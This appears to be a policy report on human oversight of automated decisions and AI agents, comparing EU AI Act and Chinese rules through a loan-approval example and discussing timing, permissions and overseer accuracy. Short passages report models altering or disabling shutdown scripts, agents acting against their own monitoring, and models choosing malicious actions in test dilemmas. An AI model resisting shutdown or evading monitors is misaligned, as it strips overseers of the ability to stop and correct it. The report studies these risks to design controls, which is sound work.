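A remote operator can sometimes help. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French transport ministry document, lists remote intervention among the functions that contribute to the safe operation of automated vehicles on set routes or in set zones. But remote intervention depends on a working connection, so the vehicle still needs a manoeuvre it can carry out alone. Providers of other systems could copy the idea of choosing among several planned stops.

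### Whether a person has time to intervene

An overseer with a good explanation and a working stop button may still be too late. For live intervention to prevent harm, the following condition must hold:

time to alert + time to read + time to decide + time to act + time to halt < time to harm

Suppose the lender pays out 60 seconds after the model approves a loan. The software flags one approval because the applicant may be using a stolen identity. The alert takes 10 seconds to reach the officer, who needs 60 seconds to read the file and 15 to decide. Pressing the button and halting the payment take another 5. The total is 10 + 60 + 15 + 5 = 90 seconds, so the money goes out 30 seconds before the officer can stop it.

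Delaying the payment is much easier than speeding up the officer's review. If the lender holds each payment for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, the officer has 810 seconds to spare. A faster decision would not solve the problem, because the process would take 75 seconds even if the officer decided instantly. The lender could shorten the reading time by showing the suspicious details first, but the officer would have to read the file in less than half the time.

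The hold makes honest borrowers wait a little longer. Since the alert arrives after 10 seconds, the lender could hold only flagged payments and let the others go out after a minute as before. This would be more convenient, but the officer would have no chance to stop a bad loan that the software failed to flag.

The 15 minutes can also run out if several alerts arrive together. The officer spends 80 seconds on each flagged payment, so 11 simultaneous alerts take 890 seconds, including the initial 10. A twelfth would take the total to 970 seconds, over the 900-second limit. The lender therefore has to decide what happens if the hold expires before anyone has reviewed the payment. If the software releases it automatically, payments flagged while the officer is away, such as at lunch, can go out unreviewed. Holding the payment until someone decides may make borrowers wait until the next morning,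 but this seems better for payments with a serious fraud warning.

Some decisions within one system also cause harm sooner than others. A refused applicant may lose little if the lender corrects the mistake the same day, whereas the lender may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. A single review deadline short enough for payments would be stricter than refusals need.

Some processes are too fast to pause for human approval. When a fault occurs on a power line, protective equipment has to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. No operator could approve that action in time, and delaying it would allow the damage it is meant to prevent. Engineers instead decide in advance what the equipment may do, and people review its actions afterwards.

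Article 14 does not state a timing condition, although human oversight is hardly effective if overseers always act too late. The contents list of prEN 18229-3 includes risk management headings for a "reaction timeframe" and for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It is not clear from the headings how a provider must calculate the timeframe, or what it must do if nobody can meet it.

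### Monitoring, alerts and later review

The draft also names three kinds of oversight measure. The table applies them to the lender's 700 daily approvals.

| | Continuous monitoring | Intervention on an alert | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The officer's task** | Watch approvals as they appear | Check payments that the software flags and holds | Examine a sample of past approvals |
| **Time available** | 60 seconds without a hold | 15 minutes | Days or weeks |
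| **Most useful controls** | Override and stop | Hold and override | Reverse and correct the model |
| **Main weakness** | Attention slips, or cases arrive too fast | The software misses some bad cases | The harm may be permanent |

Continuous monitoring would overwhelm a single officer. Each approval takes 80 seconds to check, so the day's 700 approvals would require more than 15 hours of work in an eight-hour day. Continuous monitoring makes more sense when one person follows one process and conditions can change quickly, as when an anaesthetist watches a patient during an operation.

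Alerts reduce the work considerably. If the software flags 35 approvals a day, the officer can check them in about 47 minutes. But the officer then depends on the quality of the alerts. If ten of the day's approvals are fraudulent and the software flags six of them, the officer might stop all six but never see the other four.

Later review can reveal this gap. Over 20 working days, the software would miss 80 fraudulent loans among 13,300 unflagged approvals. If an analyst examined 50 of these approvals a day, or 1,000 in total, about six of the missed loans would be among them. The money would probably be gone, but six similar cases might be enough to improve the alerts. The lender would do best to combine alerts with later review, since monitoring every approval would need two officers and still leave them little time for each approval.

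For some harms, an alert can also come before the system acts. Developers could program the lender's model to pass a file to an officer whenever its confidence is low, instead of issuing a decision. This gives the officer more time, but it does not catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Chinese rules on intervention

Under Article 15(3) of China's ethics review measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, reviewers consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the basic operation of models and systems. They also consider whether the system is robust enough for extreme situations and interference, and whether the applicant has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. Article 12 requires the applicant to submit these plans with the application. After approval, the review committee can suspend or terminate the project if its risks change.

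The measures do not define "users", who could be loan officers or applicants, or explain what "guide" adds to "control". The phrase "basic operation" matters more, because a lender could argue that its staff control the model's basic operation if they can switch it off and change its settings, even if they cannot correct an individual refusal. Reviewers might reject that argument, but nothing in Article 15(3) expressly requires them to. The same system would very probably fail to meet Article 14 of the AI Act.

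Geopolitechs also reports that algorithm audits for ride-hailing and food delivery platforms now require human override functions. It doesn't identify which rule imposes this requirement, and the ethics review measures contain no such clause.

#### From circuit breakers to models that refuse to stop

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued guidance with more specific controls. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025 with the country's computer emergency response centre. This version suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix calls for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final say.

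A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, while a one-click control needs a person to use it. The lender, which normally approves 70% of applications, could set a circuit breaker to halt automatic payments if the approval rate rose above 90% in any hour, since such a rise might indicate a fault or an attack. The breaker could respond within seconds, even at night. It would not detect a fault that left the approval rate unchanged, such as one that approved the wrong applications.

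TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. It includes the principle that AI must always remain under human control, and calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The framework cites industry reports of models that did not stop when users told them to shut down, and instead altered or disabled the shutdown script. It warns that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt.

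These reports are a good reason to take the AI Act's recital on constraints seriously. A stop command offers little protection if the model can edit the program that carries it out. The lender's scoring model cannot do this, but an AI agent with permission to change files might be able to.

TC260's framework also lists poor explainability as a risk, partly because it makes faults and errors hard to correct quickly or trace to whoever is responsible. If the lender stopped its model without knowing why it had gone wrong, it would have to either restart the model and risk the same fault or rely on the fallback for longer.

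China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued version 3.0, whereas Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260, working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Xinhua's account is more precise and helps explain why the framework has limited legal force. The legal scholar 文禹衡 explains in an interview with 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies.

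Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has done with its own voluntary framework. TC260 published a draft plan of supporting standards four months after version 1.0, and it began recruiting organisations to write a standard on grading AI risks ten days after version 2.0. A company in China would therefore be wise to build and test a stop control now, even though the framework does not require one.

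#### What Chinese scholars have proposed

A group of Chinese scholars proposed more detailed legal duties in March 2024. Article 9 of their text, translated in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), would require developers and providers to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. Article 35 would let people ask the provider to redo a decision with human participation if an AI product may significantly affect their rights. An applicant refused by an AI system could use this right without waiting for an overseer to notice the mistake.

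The draft would impose further duties on "critical AI", which includes large foundation models and systems with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity. Article 55 would require these systems to give users suitable means to supervise them effectively. Article 56 would let developers and providers interrupt operation when necessary and require them to resume it promptly once they had removed the risk. The AI Act's provision on stopping a system contains no duty to restart it. Such a duty would suit a hospital system that patients depend on, but it could pressure a company to restart before it fully understood the fault.

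The lender's model may not count as critical AI, because a loan refusal does not obviously affect someone's life, freedom or dignity in the draft's sense. The draft is stricter about public administration, courts and medicine, where an AI decision could serve only as a reference. In courts, users could also stop interacting with the AI at any time.

#### Precision and force

The AI Act is more precise about individual decisions, giving overseers specific powers over a particular output and requiring any halt to end in a safe state. The Chinese ethics review measures address control in broader terms but are more explicit about preparing for emergencies. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require an emergency plan, although a provider could hardly design a safe halt for a medical device without one. Neither text sets a maximum time for a person to intervene.

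The EU and Chinese rules also differ in legal force. Article 14 binds providers directly and is enforceable with fines, but it does not apply to the lender until December 2027, and the standard meant to fill in its details is still a draft. China's ethics review measures already apply, but they make human control one of several points for reviewers to weigh and set no fines of their own. The TC260 frameworks are voluntary, and the scholars' law is a proposal. A Chinese commercial bank that lends online is therefore bound more firmly by the banking regulator's 2020 requirement for a human review process than by any of these general texts.

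A lender operating in both the EU and China could build one set of controls around Article 14 and add the monitoring and emergency plans that Chinese reviewers look for. It could then give those reviewers the results of a test in which an officer corrected a refusal, stopped a payment during the 15-minute hold, and switched the day's remaining applications to the scorecard.

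## Setting limits on what AI agents may decide alone

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an AI agent that handles each application from start to finish. The agent reads the form, requests missing papers from the applicant, fetches bank statements, calculates the score, writes the letter and pays out the loan. Its developers give it a goal and tools, and it works out the steps itself.

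### Why agents strain the rules

Rules on explanation and override are mostly written for a system that gives one output to one reader, such as a recommended refusal on a loan officer's screen. If an agent handles 1,000 loan applications a day and takes 40 steps on each, it takes 40,000 steps a day. Checking each step for 10 seconds would take 111 hours, or 14 officers working eight hours each. If one step in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the others, about 39 of the 1,000 applications will contain at least one error.

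An early error can also affect many later actions. Suppose the agent counts an applicant's existing loan twice. It then lowers the applicant's credit card limit, reports the higher debt to a credit agency and refuses the new loan. The officer can override the refusal, but this does not restore the card limit or correct the report, and the refusal screen may mention neither.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later improved the results in its own offices with newer models and a second agent acting as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal, however, the improved system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Today's agents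 are more capable, but the losses show why reviewing outputs one at a time can fail, since an overseer might reasonably have allowed any single discount.

### Three kinds of decision in China's agent opinions

China's agent opinions of May 2026 deal directly with what an agent may decide. In the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 6 calls for clear boundaries between:

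- decisions reserved exclusively for the user;
- decisions that need the user's authorisation;
- decisions that the agent may take by itself.

Users keep the right to know what the agent does on its own and to make the final decision, and the agent must not go beyond what they have authorised. The lender's agent might therefore request a missing payslip without asking the officer first, but the officer should be able to see the request and withdraw it.

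The opinions do not specify which decisions belong in each class or who should classify them. Courts provide one fairly clear example of the reserved class. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟天一 and 刘庄, 2026), a guide from a Shenzhen court and several research institutions, warns that core judicial powers could improperly pass to agents.

It is also unclear who counts as the user. In the lender's case, the term most naturally means the company or its loan officer, so the refused applicant would not have the final say. The applicant would still have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law to demand an explanation or refuse a solely automated decision.

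Item 7 calls for built-in rules and guardrails, and for verifiable, traceable records of what agents do in important uses. With a record of all 40 steps, the officer could trace a refusal back to the loan that the agent had counted twice. The opinions suggest exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. An ordinary log might be enough for the lender if a separate program kept it and the agent could not edit it.

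Under item 11 of the opinions, supervision depends on the setting. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and other regulators would decide where agents may operate, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For example, a provider could have to withdraw a faulty loan agent from every bank using it. For everyday entertainment and office work, supervision would rely more on companies' self-assessments and platform rules.

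The opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects financial risk-control agents to face much stricter requirements than general office agents. The opinions promote using such agents for credit approval. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the opinions are part of a policy that aims for over 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. A Chinese lender can therefore expect both encouragement to use agents and closer supervision when it does.

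### What is binding, and what has followed

The opinions are not enforceable by themselves, but their wording on the user's final say resembles a requirement. They mention blockchain records and a registration platform for agents only as things to "explore". Filing, testing and recall depend on other laws, regulations and standards.

The most important of these may be a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. China's standardisation administration ordered it on 27 June 2026 and gave the drafters 18 months (国家标准委, 2026). It is due around the end of 2027, shortly after the EU's high-risk duties begin to apply to lenders.

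The order does not indicate whether the standard will include the three classes of decision. TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, had already covered limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a 90-page report on agent safety, according to AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But requirements for human intervention can weaken during drafting. The same newsletter reports that a draft rule on AI companions required a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user had suicidal thoughts. The final rule requires only "necessary intervention measures", including providing help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

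Other texts since May are less binding or cover only part of the problem:

- A national series on connecting agents gives them identity codes, or "digital ID cards" in Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). These could link a recorded action to a particular agent. According to 马, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, the series consists of guidance documents.
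- On 1 July, TC260 issued a practice guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, as USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports. Later that month, it consulted on a draft about interactions between agents and with outside tools, which recommends identity checks and access controls, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).
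- On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact that calls for behaviour controls and automatic circuit breakers. Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026) also quotes a Siemens executive who wants the degree of human supervision to depend on a task's risk.

A draft revision of China's rules on internet information services could have more force because it would require providers to obtain official approval. A law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) considers agents one form of these services. The consultation on the draft closed in August.

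Phones already face closer control. On 6 November, the industry ministry published a notice on devices with pre-installed agents. According to Xinhua, it calls for risk assessments and better testing before these devices may connect to telecoms networks, and for closer management of permissions and task execution. It also calls for app developers to declare whether they let agents operate their apps. The notice doesn't cover an agent on the lender's servers. But an applicant might use a phone agent to fill in the lender's form, and would then be the user with the final say over that agent.

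### How the AI Act applies to agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act has no separate category for agents but that its existing definitions cover them. The lender's agent would be high-risk for the same reason as its scoring model, so Article 14 would apply to it from 2 December 2027. Transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people have applied since August 2026, so the agent may already have to identify itself as AI when it writes to applicants.

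The European Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and does not explain how to oversee them under Article 14. Its AI Office has sought bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating agents.

If the lender turns a general office agent into a loan agent, it takes on a provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the amended Article 25(2) requires the agent's original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk uses. The lender could then be responsible for an agent that it cannot properly examine.

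### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a form of control that is hard to establish over agents. The powers it lists for overseers depend on people being able to follow an agent's actions in real time and on it being technically possible to stop or undo them. But agents can act faster than people can read, and several may work together.

Someone must anticipate the events that should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after some actions, such as paying a fraudster. Oversight also costs money and may remove much of the reason for using an agent.

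Gardhouse and colleagues add that deployers have few duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it when risks arise. In their reading, the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the more complex oversight measures. This gap may be narrower in practice, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If those tell the lender to have an officer approve every refusal, a lender that skips this step fails in that duty.

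The argument about kill switches is strongest for automatic ones, since an officer can press a stop button for a reason nobody predicted, though the officer still has to notice the problem in time. More importantly, Article 14 does not guarantee that every product can comply. If nobody can effectively oversee an agent that pays out loans alone, one solution is to stop it from doing so. Whether Article 14 fits agents therefore depends partly on how much autonomy companies choose to give them.

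### Permissions, spending limits and approval points

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that the more catastrophic accounts of agents unrealistically assume unlimited resources and permissions. People can restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. An officer can control which tools an agent may use even if the officer cannot follow its 40,000 steps.

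A *permission* determines what an agent can do at all. A password that opens the lender's payment system should not automatically allow every kind of payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take. The lender also has to consider how permissions combine. An agent that may change a borrower's bank details and make small payments could send money to the wrong person without exceeding either permission.

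A *spending limit* restricts how much money an agent can pay out if it fails. Suppose the lender's 700 daily loans average €5,000 each, so it lends about €440,000 an hour over an eight-hour day. If its only limit is €10,000 per payment, a faulty agent making one payment a second could send out €72 million in two hours. With an additional limit of €500,000 an hour, it could send out no more than €1 million in that time. But spending limits mainly protect the lender. They don't help the 30 people wrongly refused each day, because a refusal involves no payment.

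An *approval point* makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and other cybersecurity agencies, recommends human approval for high-impact actions. CyberScoop reports that system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge an action's importance and skip the approval that could have caught the mistake. The guidance also favours "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

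Too many approval points cause *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests out of habit. If the agent asked permission for five steps in every application, one officer would face 5,000 requests a day and have less than six seconds for each. If it asked only about the 300 refusals and 20 unusually large payments, the officer would have 90 seconds for each, which is still little time.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that running its coding agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, reduced permission requests by 84% internally. In 2026, it reported that experienced users let the agent work without asking for permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often. Letting agents act without prior approval may be sensible for software, where people can often undo mistakes, but it would be riskier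 for loan refusals, which are harder to undo.

Approving a plan instead of every step also reduces requests. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering recommends this in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). He also recommends starting agents on simple, low-risk tasks and extending their authority gradually. The lender could first let its agent collect documents, and allow payments only after months of good results. A reviewer can still miss a bad detail in a plan, so the final approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

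These controls work only if the agent cannot get around them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had sometimes acted against their own monitoring. In a Chinese study summarised by AI Safety China, eight of ten leading models misbehaved more than 65% of the time in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. The researchers designed these dilemmas to tempt the models, so the figures do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They still strengthen the case for enforcing limits in the payment system. The UK's cybersecurity agency also recommends technically enforced controls alongside human oversight for higher-risk uses, according to DIGIT.

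### Six actions of a loan agent

The table sorts six of the agent's actions into the three Chinese classes. The opinions contain no such list, so this is only one reasonable way to apply them.

| Action | Chinese class | Main European duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an applicant for a missing payslip | Agent decides | Make clear that the applicant is dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) |
| Calculate an applicant's score | Agent decides | Let the officer interpret and disregard the score (Articles 13 and 14); GDPR rules on automated decisions if the outcome relies heavily on it |
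| Request a report from a credit agency | User authorises | Have a legal basis for using the data (GDPR); log the system's operation (Article 12) |
| Pay out an approved loan | User authorises, with a standing limit of €10,000 | Let an officer intervene and halt payments safely (Article 14) |
| Refuse an application | Reserved for the officer | Let the officer override or reverse the refusal (Article 14); explain it (GDPR or Article 86) |
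| Raise its own payment limit | Reserved for the lender's management | Where appropriate, build in limits the system cannot override (Recital 73, not binding) |

Allowing only the officer to refuse applications is stricter than EU or Chinese law generally requires, since both allow some fully automated refusals. A lender could instead let the agent refuse clear cases, such as applicants below the minimum age, and send the others to an officer. The officer would then have more time for each doubtful application.

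The agent may calculate the score alone because asking permission 1,000 times a day would be pointless. But if the officer nearly always follows the score, the calculation largely determines who gets a loan, and since the *SCHUFA* ruling, EU law can treat it as the decision itself. The lender should therefore not assume that an action needs little oversight just because the agent may take it alone.

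## Appointing human overseers and testing whether they catch errors

Requiring a loan officer to make every refusal helps applicants only if the officer catches most of the wrong refusals and leaves nearly all the right ones alone. The AI Act sets conditions for these overseers but doesn't specify how many errors they must catch.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

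Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. For the lender, competence could mean that officers can assess an application without seeing the score. Training would cover this particular model, including the groups it often wrongly refuses. Officers would have authority if they could approve a refused loan themselves without it counting against them at their annual review. Support would include enough time to review each refusal, and the 96 seconds the lender's officer has is too little.

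Deployers can organise their own staff as they choose, so the lender could set up a specialist team or appoint an officer in each branch. Under Article 26(5), a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as having fulfilled its duty to monitor the system. This provision covers only monitoring, so the bank must still appoint competent overseers.

Article 14(4)(b), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. This matters particularly for systems that recommend decisions to people, as the lender's model does.

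A provider might try to comply by adding an on-screen reminder that the model makes mistakes, but officers would still have only 96 seconds. In a 2025 paper, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the focus on awareness. They argued that automation bias also results from a system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address these causes.

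### What Chinese rules require of reviewers

Chinese requirements for human reviewers vary by sector. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) keep AI in a supporting role, let judges decide whether to use it and when to stop, and hold whoever makes the decision accountable for it.

According to *China* (2025), an overview from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, nobody can enforce these opinions directly, but general disciplinary rules for judges could still cover misuse of AI. Training varies by region and is usually optional, so a judge may be accountable for a decision without having learned where the software tends to fail.

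Some courts also use AI to check judges' sentences. The high court in Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence, calculates how far the judge's sentence departs from it, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. A warning may reveal a mistake, but if judges have to justify themselves after each one, it becomes easier to stay close to the prediction. The lender would create similar pressure if its software reported every officer who often disagreed with the model.

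China's medical rules have been more specific about qualifications. *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范* (2017), which sets minimum requirements for AI-assisted diagnosis, calls for doctors with at least five years of relevant clinical experience and training at a centre designated by the provincial health authority. These qualifications are much easier to check than "necessary competence", although hospitals should confirm that the 2017 rules still apply.

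One of the quality indicators issued with those rules compares doctors' accuracy with and without AI, given the same time and staffing. It divides the difference by the higher of the two figures, so if doctors were right in 80% of cases alone and 90% with AI, the gain would be 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. Article 26 of the AI Act requires no such comparison.

More recent Chinese texts focus on who decides. *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), guidance on medical imaging research from a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee, reserves the final diagnosis and treatment plan for a doctor who considers the patient's circumstances. A draft guide summarised in LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) would require doctors to review and confirm AI diagnoses without relying on them blindly. Hospitals would still have to work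 out how to prevent blind reliance, as with the AI Act's rule on awareness.

### When an officer's corrections help

Suppose a careful review of a refusal takes five minutes. Reviewing the day's 300 refusals would take 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, so the lender would need four officers working eight-hour days. One officer could review 96 refusals a day. If the lender chose those 96 at random, the other 204 would go unchecked, and about 20 of them would be wrong. The lender would do better to choose applicants near the cutoff or with unusual files.

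Giving officers more time may not improve decisions, because they can also overturn correct refusals. Suppose the lender has enough officers to review everything, and they reverse 60% of the wrong refusals. The table shows how much the result changes with the number of the 270 correct refusals they also reverse.

| | No review | Officers reverse 20% of right refusals | Officers reverse 5% of right refusals |
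|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that stand | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Right refusals reversed | 0 | 54 | 13.5 |
| **Total errors** | **30** | **66** | **25.5** |

The officers catch the same 18 wrong refusals in both cases, but they more than double the number of errors in the first case and reduce it slightly in the second.

The general condition is simple to derive. Let *N* be the number of refusals and *p* the share that are wrong. Officers reverse a share *h* of the wrong refusals and a share *f* of the right ones. Without review there are *Np* errors. With review there are

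*Np*(1 − *h*) + *N*(1 − *p*)*f*.

Review reduces the number of errors if this is less than *Np*, which simplifies to

*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*).

At the lender, *p* is 10%, so *h* must be more than nine times *f*. If officers catch 60% of the wrong refusals, they do more harm than good once they reverse more than about 6.7% of the correct refusals.

This condition treats both errors as equally bad, which they may not be. A wrong refusal can deprive someone of a home, while a wrong approval can leave a borrower with debts they cannot repay and the lender with a loss. If a wrong refusal is *c* times as bad as a wrong approval, the left side of the condition becomes *c* × *h* × *p*. The officers who reverse 20% of right refusals would do more good than harm if *c* were greater than 3. Applicants and lenders would probably disagree about the value of *c*.

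A better model makes the officers' task harder. If only 5% of refusals were wrong, *h* would have to be more than 19 times *f* for overrides to reduce errors. The officers who reduced the errors from 30 to 25.5 would now increase them from 15 to about 20. The lender should still want the better model, but its officers would have to be more selective about which refusals they overturn.

### What experiments on overseers have found

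People who rely too much on automation follow wrong recommendations or miss problems that the system didn't flag. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that both experts and beginners are prone to this automation bias, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

Experience can reduce automation bias, though. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with assessments that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these assessments wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the assessment was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. This supports rules that require experience, such as China's five-year requirement, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in most cases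 where the assessment was wrong.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites another medical experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't show how often they were wrong, so the AI may still have helped them overall.

People do not defer more to machines than to humans in every experiment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The lender's officers might therefore defer just as much to a senior colleague, which the lender would need to consider when designing a second review.

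#### Recruiters and lenders

The experiment closest to the lender's case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

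Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

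These were experimental decisions, and professionals might take more care with real applicants. But discrimination is hard to see one file at a time, even for someone looking for it. If the lender's model refused a woman with high debt, the officer would see a plausible reason. Only a comparison with similar men would show whether the model treated her differently. Giving officers or an analyst the results for whole groups is therefore much more useful than telling officers to be alert to discrimination.

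#### People and AI compared with either alone

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro's group found the same pattern as in its later analysis of generative AI. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately, here by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two improved on the better one's results when people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

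A plausible explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task also struggle to tell when it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, which goes a little too far because a strong AI with a mediocre overseer could still make fewer errors than a weak AI with a good one. The review also measured performance across whole tasks, most of which did not involve trained overseers whose job was to prevent particular harms. Still, the review suggests that the lender should assign officers to cases where they have information the model lacks, such as a recent change of employer.

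Overseers can also lose that advantage over time. KFF Health News' *After Using AI To Help Spot Cancer, Doctors’ Own Skills Faded* reports on doctors who used AI to find precancerous growths in the colon. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was about 20% lower than before they started using AI. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the drop. The lender could have its officers assess some applications without seeing the score, which would keep them in practice and show whether their judgement was getting worse.

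### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match made by a *remote biometric identification* system before anyone acts on it. Such systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium lawfully used one to find banned visitors, a guard could not eject someone based on a match that only that guard had confirmed.

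The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be. The lender could therefore compare an applicant's photograph with their passport without two reviewers.

The requirement for two reviewers does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot make that decision itself. Even where the exception applies, Article 26(10) forbids police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match made later from recorded material. The exception is still troubling because a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, which is more serious than the lost afternoon of the stadium visitor.

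#### Why two reviewers may miss the same errors

Suppose two officers review the lender's refusals and each misses 20% of the wrongful ones, or 6 of 30. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 20% × 20% = 4%, or about one wrongful refusal a day. But if both miss the same six, the second officer catches no additional errors. In general, the share that both miss is the first officer's miss rate multiplied by the second officer's miss rate *on the wrongful refusals the first one missed*.

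Officers who work in separate rooms can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 24 of the 30 wrong refusals are easy to spot and each officer misses 5% of them, while the other six involve foreign income and each officer misses 80%. Each officer still misses 20% overall. On average, both officers miss 0.06 of the easy refusals and 3.84 of the hard ones, which is 13% of the total instead of the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. A second officer who knew about foreign income would help far more than one with the same background as the first.

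Adding a second person may not help if both see the same recommendation. In a 2000 experiment on automated monitoring, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the system had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The crews worked together, whereas Article 14(5) requires each person to confirm the result separately, which should catch more errors. To get the full benefit, the deployer would have to hide the first person's answer from the second.

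Overseers also need to be competent. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on a face recognition system that screened passport applications. Participants looked for a person in lists of possible matches and made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher. A deployer that counts daily use of the software as training could appoint two reviewers who are both poor at the task.

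#### How the two votes combine

Adding a second reviewer also changes how many correct outputs are overturned. The next table shows the results, assuming that each officer catches 80% of wrong refusals and reverses 5% of correct ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| | One officer | Two officers, refusal stands only if both confirm it | Two officers, refusal reversed only if both agree |
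|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that stand | 6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Right refusals reversed | 13.5 | 26.3 | 0.7 |
| **Total errors** | **19.5** | **27.5** | **11.5** |

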